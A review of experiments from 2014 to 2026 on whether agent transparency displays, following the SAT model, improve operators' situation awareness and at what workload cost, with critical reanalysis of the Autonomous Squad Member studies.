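# Do agent transparency displays raise operators' situation awareness, and at what workload cost? The experimental evidence, 2014 to 2026

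## Situation awareness, workload and how they are measured

An agent transparency display shows a person what an automated agent is doing, why, what it predicts will happen and how certain that prediction is. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have tested such displays since 2014, many of them at or with the US Army Research Laboratory. They want to know whether the displays leave operators better informed, and how much more effort and time it takes to use the extra information.

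Suppose an operator in a command post supervises three unmanned trucks through a planning agent. The agent proposes sending Truck 2 to a bridge by the river road, and the operator must accept or reject the plan. The screen could show only the route, or it could add the reason (the main road may be mined), the predicted arrival time, and a note that the figure for the river's depth is a guess. Each addition helps the operator check the proposal but takes time to read while the other two trucks are moving. To decide what to show, the screen's designer needs to measure both what the operator knows (situation awareness) and the effort it takes to know it (workload).

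Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, defined agent transparency as an interface's ability to help an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. Their SAT model sorts the information a display shows into transparency levels. The awareness levels below describe what the operator knows, and an operator can be poorly informed even when the display shows all of this information.

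### What situation awareness is, and why automation can lower it

The usual definition comes from the human-factors engineer Mica Endsley, who treats situation awareness as "a state of knowledge" about a changing environment. It has three levels, and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on research needs, still uses them:

- Awareness Level 1 is perception. The operator has noticed that Truck 2 has left the main road and slowed down.
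- Awareness Level 2 is comprehension. The operator understands that the agent is steering around a suspected mine, so the delay is deliberate and not a fault.
- Awareness Level 3 is projection. The operator sees that at this speed Truck 2 will reach the bridge after its escort has left.

The agent is part of the situation operators need to understand. The National Academies list an AI system's goals, task status, data validity, confidence and projected actions among the things people need to know about it.

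Handing work to automation can erode situation awareness. Operators who plan a route by hand build awareness by studying the map, weighing the roads and picturing the journey, but they can skip all of that when they only approve a finished route. Monitoring is also tedious, so attention drifts, especially when the agent has been right for a long time, and automation often removes feedback that manual control used to supply. Researchers call this being "out of the loop". Experiments that compare lower with higher degrees of automation mostly show that more automation improves routine performance and tends to reduce workload, but also reduces awareness and leaves operators less able to cope when the automation fails. These losses seem most likely once automation moves from analysing information to choosing an action, as a planning agent does.

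*AI Guardrails for Human Use*, a set of slides on the US nuclear regulator's website, also warns that people working with AI have lower awareness and take over less well. According to the summary of the National Academies (2022) report, real-time transparency significantly compensates for these out-of-the-loop losses. The experiments since 2014 provide evidence on how far that is true and how much workload transparency adds.

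### Measuring what the operator knows

Researchers have no agreed way to measure situation awareness. In *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023) note that US defence testers often have to show that a system maintains or improves situation awareness, but have no standard method for quantifying it, and that its treatment varies between programmes and is sometimes poor.

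The best-known technique is the freeze probe. Its standard form is SAGAT, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, which Endsley developed for fighter cockpits. The experimenter begins by analysing the task to list what the operator needs to know, and turns that list into a bank of questions covering all three awareness levels. For the truck operator, questions about the agent might run:

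- Level 1: Which road is the agent sending Truck 2 along?
- Level 2: Which constraint led the agent to prefer the river road?
- Level 3: If the agent keeps to its plan, which truck will reach the bridge first?

After a few practice stops, the operator begins the mission. At a random moment, usually after the first three minutes, the simulation stops and every display goes blank. The operator answers a random selection of questions from memory, guessing where unsure. The mission resumes after a fixed time, usually no more than two minutes, and there may be several stops in a run. The right answers for things like position and speed come from the simulation's log. An expert with full information may have to judge the answers on comprehension and projection. The experimenter marks each answer right or wrong, with some tolerance (within 10 miles per hour of the true speed, for example), and counts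 skipped questions as wrong. The results are reported as the percentage correct for each question or each awareness level.

Randomizing the questions keeps operators from preparing for them. If every question concerned the agent, people would learn to watch the agent, and an apparent gain in awareness could reflect attention taken away from the terrain. Transparency studies are more exposed to this problem than most, because a screen that shows the agent's reason will help people answer a question about it. Better evidence comes from questions whose answers the screen does not show, or from questions about the trucks' surroundings.

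The blank screen is the most disputed part of the freeze-probe method because it makes the probe partly a memory test. *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance* (Durso, Hackworth and colleagues, 1999) argues that awareness sometimes consists of knowing where to look. For example, an air traffic controller need only know where to find an aircraft's call sign. The paper adds that controllers can be surprisingly poor at answering freeze-probe questions about information that would normally be in plain view.

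Their alternative is a real-time query called the situation-present assessment method (SPAM), in which the displays stay on and the task continues. In their study, 12 air traffic control instructors handled simulated traffic and occasionally had to answer a landline. When the controller picked up, the experimenter read out a question with two possible answers and started a timer. Some questions concerned the present ("Which has the lower altitude, TWA799 or AAL957?") and some the future, such as whether two named aircraft would come into conflict. Most people can eventually answer correctly because the answer is on the screen, so the main score is how long they take. Controllers with good situation awareness answer at once because they don't have to search the display.

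Real-time queries don't pause the task, so they suit work that can't be stopped. But answering them adds to the operator's work, and a slow answer may mean that the operator was busy. Transparency displays make slow answers even harder to interpret, because a fuller screen takes longer to search. A slower answer could therefore reflect clutter as easily as poor situation awareness.

Self-ratings are the easiest measure to collect. In the version of the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) that Durso and colleagues used, controllers marked four lines to rate the demand on their attention, their supply of attention, their understanding, and their awareness. The usual SART score is understanding minus the difference between demand and supply, U − (D − S). Operators cannot rate what they failed to notice, so the score is closer to a measure of confidence than of knowledge. Because higher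 demand lowers the score, a display that takes more work to read can reduce it even if the operator has learned more from the display.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a meta-review, interprets evidence from systematic reviews of these measures across domains. Freeze probes have the most evidence of validity. In 152 studies where awareness was expected to differ between conditions, SAGAT (a freeze-probe method) detected a difference in about 85%, against 64% for SPAM (a real-time query method). Most of this support comes from reviews by Endsley, who devised SAGAT, so it is not fully independent. Self-ratings mostly do not correlate with freeze probes or real-time queries. It seems reasonable to give freeze probes more weight than self-ratings, and to treat real-time queries as informative but confounded with workload. Whether people with higher scores also perform better is a separate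 question.

### Measuring the cost

Hart (2006) describes workload in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* as the cost to the human operator of meeting the demands of a mission. Two operators may perform equally well while one is close to exhaustion, and performance scores alone would not show the difference. Hart also found that studies report positive, negative and zero correlations between workload and situation awareness, so researchers cannot infer one from the other.

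The NASA-TLX questionnaire is the usual measure of workload. The operator rates a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, own performance, effort and frustration. Each scale is a line with 20 intervals, and the experimenter converts the operator's mark to a number from 0 to 100. In the full procedure in NASA's manual, the operator also compares the 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times it was picked, from 0 to 5. To get the overall score, the experimenter multiplies each rating by its weight, adds the results and divides by 15.

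Suppose an operator gives mental demand 70, time pressure 60, effort 55, performance 40, frustration 30 and physical demand 10, with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The weighted score is 865 / 15, or about 58. Many researchers skip the weights and take the plain average, known as Raw TLX, which here gives about 44. A weighted score in one study is therefore not comparable with a raw score in another. Hart reviewed 29 studies that compared the two versions and found the raw one sometimes more sensitive, sometimes less and sometimes the same. *An examination of the interrelationships among NASA-TLX dimensions utilizing the DEMATEL method* treats the plain average as appropriate only when the six scales matter about equally for the task.

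Other weaknesses matter more for display studies. People rate a task relative to the one they have just done, so the order of the displays can shift the scores. There is also no agreed score above which workload is too high. The HRI Scale Database's catalogue entry *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025) gives the questionnaire only 38% on a checklist for how to build a scale. However, Hart's survey of 550 studies concludes that NASA-TLX has responded reliably to experimentally important changes over 20 years. This is a good reason to keep using it to compare two displays within one experiment, but a weaker reason to rely on the absolute scores.

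An operator who fills in a questionnaire at the end has to average over the whole mission. *Human Mental Workload*, a survey, reports that such ratings give little detail about how workload changes over time and become less reliable for long tasks. Experimenters can instead ask for ratings during the task, such as a single number every few minutes. This can catch a short peak, such as the half minute in which two trucks need decisions at once, but it interrupts the operator again. NASA's manual describes a compromise in which operators rate each segment afterwards while watching a replay. In two simulations, the replay ratings correlated highly with ratings given at the time.

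Three other measures do not depend on the operator's opinion. The first is decision time, the interval between the agent's proposal and the operator's answer. Because it is measured in seconds, it is easy to interpret as a delay, but it is an ambiguous sign of workload. An operator may spend four extra seconds struggling with a crowded screen or doing the checking that the designer wanted to encourage. Likewise, a fast answer can come from a clear display or from an operator who has stopped reading it.

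In the secondary-task method, the operator does a second job alongside the main one, such as spotting people on a separate video feed. *Measuring mental workload in assistive wearable devices* explains that performance on the second task reflects the load of the first. If operators miss more people on the video when the agent's screen shows more information, the screen has probably used up spare attention. This inference holds only if operators keep giving the main task priority.

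Eye tracking records where operators look, for how long, and how wide their pupils are. Pupils widen as mental processing grows heavier, starting within 100 to 200 milliseconds. They also respond to emotion, room lighting, screen brightness, age and lack of sleep, according to *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index*. Screen brightness is a confound because adding text and graphics to a display can change its brightness. A long look at the panel with the agent's reasons may show either interest or difficulty in following them.

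### Accepting and rejecting advice

Knowing more should help the operator use the agent better. Chen and colleagues describe the possible outcomes using signal detection theory, a framework for scoring yes-or-no decisions. There are four, because the agent's advice can be right or wrong and the operator can accept or reject it.

| Agent's advice | Operator's decision | Outcome | Sign of |
|---|---|---|---|
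| Right | Accepts | Proper use | Calibrated trust |
| Right | Rejects | Disuse | Too little trust |
| Wrong | Accepts | Misuse | Too much trust |
| Wrong | Rejects | Correct rejection | Calibrated trust |

They add one more case, labelled simply "error", in which the operator overrides a bad plan with another bad one.

Trust calibration is the match between an operator's trust in an agent, or reliance on it, and the agent's actual reliability. Experimenters can compare ratings on a trust questionnaire with the agent's true accuracy, or infer calibration from behaviour, using the rates of proper use (accepting right proposals) and correct rejection (rejecting wrong ones). They need both rates because operators with the same number of good decisions can rely on the agent differently. Suppose an agent makes 30 proposals and 24 are right. One operator accepts all 30, while another accepts 20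 of the right ones and rejects 4 of the 6 wrong ones. Both make 24 good decisions, but the first has a correct-rejection rate of zero and the second has a rate of 67%, with some disuse because 4 right proposals were rejected. Accepting everything looks like complacency, which means accepting what an automated agent does or proposes without adequate checking. Chen and colleagues link complacency to errors of omission, where the operator misses a problem because the automation raised no alert, and errors of commission, where the operator follows the automation despite other signs that it is wrong.

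More trust is therefore not a success in itself. Chen and colleagues say they do not expect trust to rise with transparency, since a good display of an unreliable agent should lower it. Most of these experiments also measure the correct-rejection rate imprecisely, because wrong proposals have to be fairly rare for the agent to seem worth using. With six wrong proposals, one changed answer moves an operator's rate by 17 percentage points.

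### Reading the statistics

An invented experiment can illustrate the statistics these studies report. Thirty operators use a plain display and average 64% on freeze probes, while thirty others use a fuller display and average 70%. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average, is 12 points in each group.

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two displays were equally good. Here it is about 0.06. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, so this result is not quite significant. The p-value is not the probability that the display has no effect. It also depends heavily on sample size. With sixty operators in each group and the same averages and spread, p would be about 0.007.

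Effect sizes describe how big a difference is. Cohen's d divides the difference between the averages by the standard deviation, which here gives 6 / 12 = 0.5. Researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in scores associated with the display, after excluding variation that the analysis attributes to other factors. Here it is about 0.06, also a medium effect (the customary thresholds are 0.01, 0.06 and 0.14). If the same people use both displays, the analysis also excludes stable differences between individuals, which usually makes partial eta squared larger for the same gain in points, so comparing it across studies with different designs is risky.

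A confidence interval gives the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. More strictly, if researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. For the invented study, the interval runs from about −0.2 to 12.2 points, so the fuller display might have no effect on awareness or might raise it by about 12 points.

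This range matters most when a study reports that a display added no workload. Suppose the NASA-TLX difference is not significant, and its interval runs from 4 points lower to 9 points higher with the display. Those data are consistent with a display that adds no workload and with one that operators would find noticeably more tiring. The interval supports the claim of no added workload only if it excludes every increase that would matter in practice.

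## 2014: the three-level transparency model and its predictions

Before 2014, researchers used "transparency" to mean several things, including explanations of a robot's odd behaviour and figures for how reliable an automated tool was. Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, pointed out that they had considered each of these in isolation. The SAT model, which Chen and colleagues published in April 2014, put these kinds of information into one scheme that display designers could work from. It also gave experimenters a ready-made set of displays to compare, which probably helps explain why several later studies adopted it.

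### Where the model came from

Chen and colleagues combined three older ideas. One was the method, from Endsley's theory of situation awareness, of listing what a person needs to know at each level. They applied it only to the agent, covering its task, its logic and the outcomes it predicts.

The belief-desire-intention framework, which Rao and Georgeff set out in 1995, describes an agent by its beliefs (its information about the world), its desires (its goals) and its intentions (the goals it has committed to). *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, describes a cycle in which the agent updates its beliefs from its sensors and from messages, selects a goal, and carries out a plan. A supply robot might have the belief that a wall blocks the street, the goal of reaching the squad by dusk,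 and the intention of going round the block. An operator who sees only that the robot has turned can't tell which belief or goal produced the turn.

The remaining source was John Lee's work on trust in automation. Lee and See argued in 2004 that trust depends on a system's purpose, process and performance. If an unmanned vehicle looks for threats along a route, finding them is its purpose. Its process is how its algorithm works, for instance whether it only watches an area or identifies threats within a certain distance. Its performance is how well it does this, and the operator should know if it is unreliable in some kinds of terrain. Lee later proposed that displays show all three, with their history, in a form simple enough not to overwhelm the operator.

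### One proposal, from Level 1 to +U

At transparency Level 1, the display shows the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. Level 2 shows the agent's reasoning, including the constraints and opportunities it considered. Level 3 shows what the agent projects will happen, including the likely consequences, the chance of success or failure, and the uncertainty of these projections.

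Bhaskara reproduces some of the wording from an Army planning experiment, which makes a convenient example. An agent recommends a plan for finding a man near a military base, using a drone called Hawk and a second vehicle called Panther. Slightly adapted, the display builds up like this:

| Transparency level | What the display adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | Plan A sends Hawk and Panther to search for the man. |
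| 2 | Hawk is the fastest drone. Panther can avoid pedestrians. Both are good at searching where visibility is poor. A chart shows how much weight the agent gave to time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage. |
| 3 | Hawk should arrive first, and Panther should move quickly along the base road. |
| +U | The agent doesn't know how long the search will take. It assumes a short one. |

Suppose the operator has just heard over the radio that the man ran into a large wood. At Level 1 the plan looks sensible, and nothing on the screen relates to the radio message. Level 2 shows that the agent gave speed a lot of weight, so the operator might question that priority. Level 3 shows that both vehicles will arrive quickly, which makes the plan look even better. Only the +U line shows that the plan rests on an assumption the operator has good reason to doubt, and that a slower drone with more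 fuel might be better. Without the radio message, the same line would have been one more thing to read and would probably not have changed the decision.

The boundaries between the levels are loose. Chen and colleagues list the agent's history of past performance under both Level 2 and Level 3. Bhaskara reviewed five studies and found that the amount of information at each level varied among them. Two experiments that both report an effect of "Level 2" may therefore have tested quite different displays.

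### Where uncertainty belongs

Chen and colleagues put uncertainty in Level 3 because projections depend on things that nobody knows precisely. Cha, Barnes and Chen (2019) acknowledge in *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* that this goes beyond Endsley's original theory. They defend the addition by arguing that operators who know an agent's limits as well as its predictions can anticipate problems and adapt their plans.

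An agent can be unsure about the present as well as the future. In the 2014 design for a supply robot, a blue icon of a phone mast means that the robot needs more information about signal strength, and Chen and colleagues treat this as Level 2. An old weather report makes the agent's information about current conditions, which belongs to Level 1, less certain. It therefore makes sense that some later experiments put uncertainty in a separate +U condition, which also lets experimenters measure whether uncertainty information helps beyond the projections.

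Designers also have to decide how to express uncertainty. A bare probability is often a poor choice because people tend to underrate changes near the ends of the scale. If a plan's chance of success rises from 50% to 55%, the odds move from 1:1 to about 1.2:1. A rise from 95% to 99% looks about as large, but it moves the odds from 19:1 to 99:1, and the plan now fails once in 100 attempts instead of once in 20. Chen and colleagues suggest using ranges and graphics instead of single numbers, and giving special training to operators who have to interpret extreme values.

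### Levels that stand alone, and trust that can fall

Chen and colleagues reject the idea that each level of the SAT model depends on the one below it. The model shares its numbering with Endsley's, in which projection does depend on comprehension, and comprehension on perception. But they suggest that an operator under time pressure may need only the proposed action (Level 1) and its projected outcome (Level 3), without Level 2.

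Experimenters have mostly not tested whether operators need the agent's reasons (Level 2) to benefit from its projections (Level 3). As Bhaskara notes, a higher transparency condition typically includes everything in the lower ones, so studies usually compare Level 1, Levels 1+2 and Levels 1+2+3. If operators do best with the fullest display, the experimenter can't tell whether they would have done as well without the reasons. Finding out would take a fourth display with Levels 1+3. This matters for workload because reasons are often presented as text, and leaving them out might save the most reading.

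Chen and colleagues also expect operators' trust to match the agent's reliability, so an agent that is right most of the time should get a moderate level of trust. Higher trust with a fuller display therefore confirms the model only if the study also shows that the agent was reliable enough to justify it.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) raises the complication that operators may come to trust a fairly unreliable agent more when it shows its uncertainty, because they learn that it flags the cases in which it is likely to be wrong. This can be reasonable, since an operator can trust the agent's warnings while distrusting many of its proposals, but a single trust rating at the end of a mission combines the two.

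### Lyons's account and the two-way model

Lyons sorted transparency by subject rather than by level. In this scheme, the robot should convey its general purpose, its current task and progress, how it analyses information, and its understanding of the environment. Lyons also wanted transparency to cover the human side, meaning who is responsible for which tasks and whether the robot has detected that its operator is tired or overloaded. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) describes Chen's levels and Lyons's dimensions as the two main approaches in the literature.

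The two overlap a good deal. One of Lyons's examples is a robot that locates emergencies by combining satellite images with ground sensors. An operator who knows this can take over the navigation after learning that somebody has compromised the sensors. Chen and colleagues would call that Level 2 information. The more important difference is that Lyons counts training as a way of achieving transparency. If operators learn a robot's purpose and methods before the mission, the screen doesn't need to explain them while they work. Lyons therefore advises caution about studies in which novices use a robot briefly, since a deep understanding of the system could change how people rely on it. This objection applies to most display experiments.

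The 2018 paper took up Lyons's teamwork dimension and extended the SAT model to communication in both directions, because agents were becoming more like teammates and reporting to the operator was no longer enough. In the extended model, the operator also shares goals, reasoning and projections with the agent. For example, an agent might show that its plan respects three constraints, and an operator with a fresh intelligence report could tell it to ignore one of them. The agent would then revise its plan, reasons and projections, since a change in any of these affects the others. The extension is sensible, but telling the agent things takes time and attention, a demand the 2014 model did not have to consider. The chat box suggested in the paper would require either extensive operator training or an agent that is good at understanding ordinary language.

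### What the model predicts

In Chen and colleagues' model, the display improves the operator's understanding of the agent, which leads to calibrated trust, better decisions about when to use the agent, and, as a result, better performance. Experimenters can test each of these steps.

According to the 2018 paper, Level 1 information supports the operator's perception of the agent's actions, Level 2 supports comprehension and Level 3 supports projection. So adding the agent's reasons to a display should mainly improve answers to comprehension questions (awareness Level 2), and adding its projections should mainly improve answers to projection questions (awareness Level 3). If all the scores rose together, the cause might be something more general, such as greater interest in the screen. The prediction covers only awareness of the agent, not of the operator's surroundings.

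Transparency should raise the rates of both proper use and correct rejection. Chen and colleagues distinguish reliance from compliance in an unusual way. Reliance is how far the operator leans on the agent rather than on other sources such as intelligence reports, and compliance is whether the operator goes along with what the agent proposes. Rates of proper use and correct rejection measure compliance. They would not show that an operator had stopped looking at anything except the agent's panel if the operator's decisions stayed the same.

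More information should increase workload, because the operator has more to read and process. Chen and colleagues name two things that could offset this, one of which is having the agent do calculations that the operator would otherwise do. Suppose Hawk is 30 km away and flies at 120 km/h, while Panther is 15 km away and drives at 45 km/h. An operator with only these figures has to work out that Hawk will take 15 minutes and Panther 20. A Level 3 display can show both times, which adds text but reduces the operator's work.

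The other offset is to integrate the information into graphics. Chen and colleagues describe a proposal by Kilgore and Voshell in which the size of a vehicle's icon on the map shows how soon it could reach the target, and its opacity shows how well it suits the task. The operator can see at a glance why the agent passed over the nearest vehicle. A drop-down menu of specifications is a poor alternative because the figures vanish when operators move off it, so they have to memorise them.

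These offsets make the workload prediction hard to refute, because a rise is what Chen and colleagues expected and the lack of one can be attributed to the graphics or the precomputed projections. A stricter test would show the same information in two formats, or compare reasons with projections. Reasons usually add reading and save the operator little calculation, so on this account Level 2 should take more effort than Level 3. The same argument applies to decision time, since reading also takes time.

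### What earlier experiments had found

There was already some evidence on parts of this chain. Lyons cites a 2009 experiment by Wang and colleagues in which information about a system's reliability helped people calibrate their trust. Lyons also cites a 2003 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people used an imperfect automated aid to find a target in pictures of woodland. Their trust fell after the aid made errors, but it recovered faster if they had learned why the aid failed. Lyons interprets this result as better calibration, though faster recovery is only desirable if the aid was still worth using.

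Chen and colleagues describe two more studies that bear on workload and on which information to show. Rovira and colleagues coloured each source of information behind an automated scheduler green, yellow or red according to its reliability, and found that performance suffered less when the task became demanding. Bass and colleagues studied people judging air traffic with an automated aid. Graphics showing the uncertainty in aircraft speed and heading helped more than the aid's probability estimate, with or without the logic behind it. Adding the projected flight path did not significantly improve accuracy further. The logic and the projected path correspond roughly to Levels 2 and 3, so these results are slight evidence against the idea that more levels are always better.

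The most relevant result came from Helldin and colleagues, who tested fighter pilots in 2014 with an aid for classifying targets. They compared three displays:

- text about the object, with no automated support;
- the same text plus the aid's suggested classification;
- the text and the suggestion, plus a graph of the sensor values behind it, set against uncertain historical values.

Pilots classified the most targets correctly and trusted the aid most with the third display, but they reported slightly higher workload and were no more confident in their decisions. They took longer to decide with either display that included a suggestion than with the text alone.

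The 2018 paper cites this as a case in which transparency improved accuracy and trust but required more time and effort. That is a fair summary, but decisions were already slower when the aid offered a bare suggestion, so some of the delay probably came from having a second opinion to consider. It is also unclear whether the pilots did better because they understood the aid or because the graph gave them more information about the target. Higher trust does not show that their trust was better calibrated. The results cover decisions, trust and effort, so they don't show whether the pilots' situation awareness improved.

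Helldin's doctoral thesis, *Transparency for future semi-automated systems*, similarly concluded from prototypes in several domains that transparency can improve operators' performance and trust calibration but may also increase their workload and slow their decisions. The pilots generally thought, however, that after longer training, the aid would help them make better decisions faster.

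## 2015 to 2017: probing awareness of a robot squad member

Helldin and colleagues showed that fighter pilots classified more targets with a fuller display, but they did not measure what the pilots knew. The US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida measured what operators knew in a series of experiments on the Autonomous Squad Member (ASM), a simulated robotic mule that carries supplies for an infantry squad on foot and makes its own way to a rally point. The ASM chooses actions such as moving on, going round an obstacle or taking cover, and predicts how the action will affect its resources. The soldiers around it have their own jobs and can only glance at its screen.

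### Three displays and eight questions

Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, tested 45 college students in three groups of 15. The students watched a vehicle icon move along a set path on a map and had to keep track of how the robot was doing. Each group used one display throughout:

- The status display had four icons for the robot's perception, battery, mechanical condition and communications, which turned green, yellow or red as the mission went on.
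- The zone display added coloured regions to the map. Red regions meant possible shelling, jammed communications or difficult ground. Green regions meant friendly fire support, clear communications or easy ground.
- The projection display added a second set of icons for the resources the robot expected to have at the end of the route. It also used the opacity of a zone to show whether the information about it was certain.

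These correspond roughly to Level 1, Levels 1+2 and Levels 1+2+3 of the SAT model, with uncertainty included in the last. The match at Level 2 is loose because the robot followed a predefined path and had no choice of route to explain. The zones instead showed the conditions that affected it.

Boyce and colleagues predicted that awareness, trust and workload would all rise with each addition. After about 45 minutes of training, the students watched six scenarios. Each of eight questions came up three times per scenario, so every student answered each question 18 times. The table gives the average percentage correct.

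| Question | Status display | Zone display | Projection display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which resources are currently green? | 92.4 | 85.9 | 86.7 |
| Which resources were last reduced? | 79.3 | 86.9 | 76.3 |
| Which resource does the robot need to be least concerned about? | 81.7 | 78.3 | 76.8 |
| How many times have you stopped to answer questions? | 63.3 | 72.8 | 68.2 |
| When did your current status last change? | 59.5 | 62.7 | 64.3 |
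| How many hazard zones are currently visible? | 60.8 | 88.4 | 89.1 |
| What type of hazard did the robot last go through? | 37.1 | 79.0 | 80.6 |
| Why were the resources reduced? | 30.8 | 85.5 | 79.2 |

All three groups could answer the top five questions. The researchers dropped the question about the number of stops because its scores varied much more in one group than in the others, which breaks an assumption of their statistical test. On the other four, the groups averaged 78.2%, 78.4% and 76.0%, with the lowest score from the group shown the most information. More information on the screen did not produce more right answers.

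The overall test, a multivariate analysis of variance, nevertheless gave p = 0.014. This analysis checks whether the groups differ on any weighted combination of the four scores, so it can give a significant result when the averages are almost equal if the groups do well on different questions. That seems to have happened here, since the students with the status display were best at saying which resources were green and those with the zone display were best at saying which had just fallen. When the researchers compared the groups on each question and corrected for the number of comparisons, they found no significant difference.

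Boyce and colleagues count the overall test as partial support for their prediction. This is generous, because they had predicted that awareness would rise with each level, and the p-value doesn't show the direction of any difference. They also chose the four questions after an initial look at the data, which makes the p-value somewhat less trustworthy. In the abstract, they more cautiously report that the questions showed no significant differences among the displays.

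The experiment was also a weak test of the projection display, because none of the eight questions plainly asked what would happen next, so students had no question on which to use the projected resources they had studied. When the researchers compared only the zone and projection groups, on six questions, they found almost no sign of a difference (p = 0.978).

At the end, the students said which parts of the screen they had found useful. In the zone group, 11 of 15 named the zones. In the projection group, 12 of 15 named the current status icons, 3 named the zones, and nobody named the projected icons or the uncertainty markings. Boyce and colleagues suggest that people given a lot of information rely on the most basic parts. But the projection group answered the questions about hazards as well as the zone group did, so they had evidently read the zones. A simpler explanation is that the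 students had no decisions to make, so the projections were of little use to them.

### When the screen does not hold the answer

The biggest differences in the table are in the last three questions, which Boyce and colleagues left out of the comparison between the three groups. One was "Why were the resources reduced?" Students with the status display could see the battery icon turn from green to yellow, but the screen gave no reason, so their correct answer was "I don't know". After the initial analysis, the researchers decided that this was unfair to the status group.

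Showing the zones produces no gain in awareness on the four shared questions. Averaging over all eight questions gives the groups scores of 63%, 80% and 78%, a large apparent gain. The researchers note that the differences would have been even larger with the excluded questions.

Excluding these questions was right, because they test the display as much as the operator. A moderately attentive operator could learn from the zone display why the battery had run down, but nobody could learn it from the status display. The difference in scores therefore follows from what the experimenter put on each screen. The scores do show that the students could use the zones after a short training session, though 15% to 21% of their answers to the "why" question were wrong even with the relevant zones on the screen.

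It is also unclear what the status group's 30.8% measures. These students could not know the reason, so a high score showed only that they had realised "I don't know" was the accepted answer. Their scores had a standard deviation of 32 percentage points, against 13 and 17 in the other groups. Students in this group who did better on the green resources question tended to do worse on the last hazard question (a correlation of −0.58). With 15 people that correlation is imprecise, but it gives little reason to think the hazard question measured attention to the screen. Counting "I don't know" as wrong would have been no better, since the status group would then have scored zero by design.

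The excluded question may be the one a soldier would most want answered, since knowing why the robot's battery is falling matters more than remembering when the icon last changed colour. That is a good reason to put the information on the screen, but it doesn't show that operators understand the situation better beyond having read the screen. Testing that requires questions that every group could attempt and no display answers outright, such as "Which resource will fall next if the robot keeps to this path?" Someone with the status display could extrapolate from the recent trend, and someone with the zone display could work it out from the zones ahead.

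Questions that operators can answer from any of the displays can be used to test whether new information crowds out the old. The status group led by about 6 points on the question about green resources, which is consistent with crowding out, but the difference is too small to be significant with groups of this size.

### Does "no significant workload cost" mean no cost?

Boyce and colleagues measured workload with a single rating from 1 to 5 during each scenario and with NASA-TLX after it. They found no significant difference on either measure and concluded that workload did not increase with the added information. Their reported NASA-TLX test checked whether the pattern across the six scales differed between groups (p = 0.752), rather than whether the total did. But they also give the totals, so readers can easily calculate how large a workload increase would be consistent with the data.

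The status group's average was 38.08 (standard deviation 18.49) and the projection group's was 41.38 (standard deviation 15.91), with 15 people in each. The difference is 3.30 points in the direction of more workload. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary from one sample of students to another, is

√(18.49²/15 + 15.91²/15) = √(22.79 + 16.88) ≈ 6.30.

For two groups of 15, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.05 standard errors, or 12.9 points, either side of the difference, so it runs from about −10 to +16.

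So the data are compatible with a display that made the task anywhere from 10 points easier to 16 points harder, the latter being about 40% more than the status group's score. The best single estimate is a small increase in workload (Cohen's d is about 0.19). With groups this small, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 18 points. Reliably detecting a 5-point increase would take nearly 190 people per group. Boyce and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small and say that the results serve better as a pilot study.

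The task was also unlikely to reveal any added workload. The students only watched and answered questions, and the experimenters watched them on camera in case they started to fall asleep. People with that much attention to spare can read a few more icons with almost no extra effort, but a soldier who is also looking out for threats might not be able to.

### Sixty people, four displays and a second task

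In *The Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human Interaction With An Autonomous Robotic Agent*, Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues (2015) also found no gain in awareness. Their participants supervised a robot in simulated urban environments with one of three levels of information, and the added information did not create excess workload. The same four researchers wrote this paper and the Boyce report, and both compare three groups, so they may overlap and should not count as independent evidence.

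*Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017) reports the next experiment, which was better designed. Sixty participants monitored the robot's display while looking for threats in a virtual environment. Each person used all four displays, in an order that varied between people. When the robot met an obstacle and reacted to it, the simulation paused and the participant answered SAGAT-style freeze-probe questions. The questions covered the robot's status, reasoning and projected outcomes, which correspond to the three levels of awareness.

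*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes what the displays contained. The researchers had by then moved the main information into a small panel of icons, which they had tested with users:

- Level 1 showed the robot's location, goal and resources, and what it had perceived of the environment and the squad.
- Levels 1+2 added the main "motivator" behind the robot's current action, such as saving time or saving resources.
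- Levels 1+2+3 added the predicted outcome, including the resources the robot would use and its time of arrival. Red blocks showed the size of the expected loss, from one block for a low loss to three for a severe one.
- Levels 1+2+3+U added uncertainty. A faint block meant a loss that might happen, and a hazard whose position the robot was unsure of had a larger halo around its icon.

Participants understood the robot's reasoning better with Levels 1+2+3 than with Levels 1+2, and predicted its future state better than with either of the smaller displays. Their perception of its current status did not differ between displays, and uncertainty information brought no further gain. The awareness gains were medium effects (eta squared = 0.061 and 0.066), but the display accounted for only about 6% of the variation in scores.

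*Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2016) had already reported the same pattern with the same four kinds of display, so this conference paper and the 2017 article probably describe the same experiment.

The results only partly fit the SAT model, in which reasons should improve comprehension and projections should improve prediction. Projections did improve prediction, but adding reasons (Levels 1+2) did not significantly improve comprehension over Level 1. Comprehension improved only when projections were added as well, and even then it was not significantly better than with Level 1 alone. Perhaps people understand why a robot is taking a detour when they can see what the detour will save. The displays may also have overlapped, because the Level 1 display already showed the strongest current influence on the robot's reasoning, which would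 have left the Level 2 icon with little to add.

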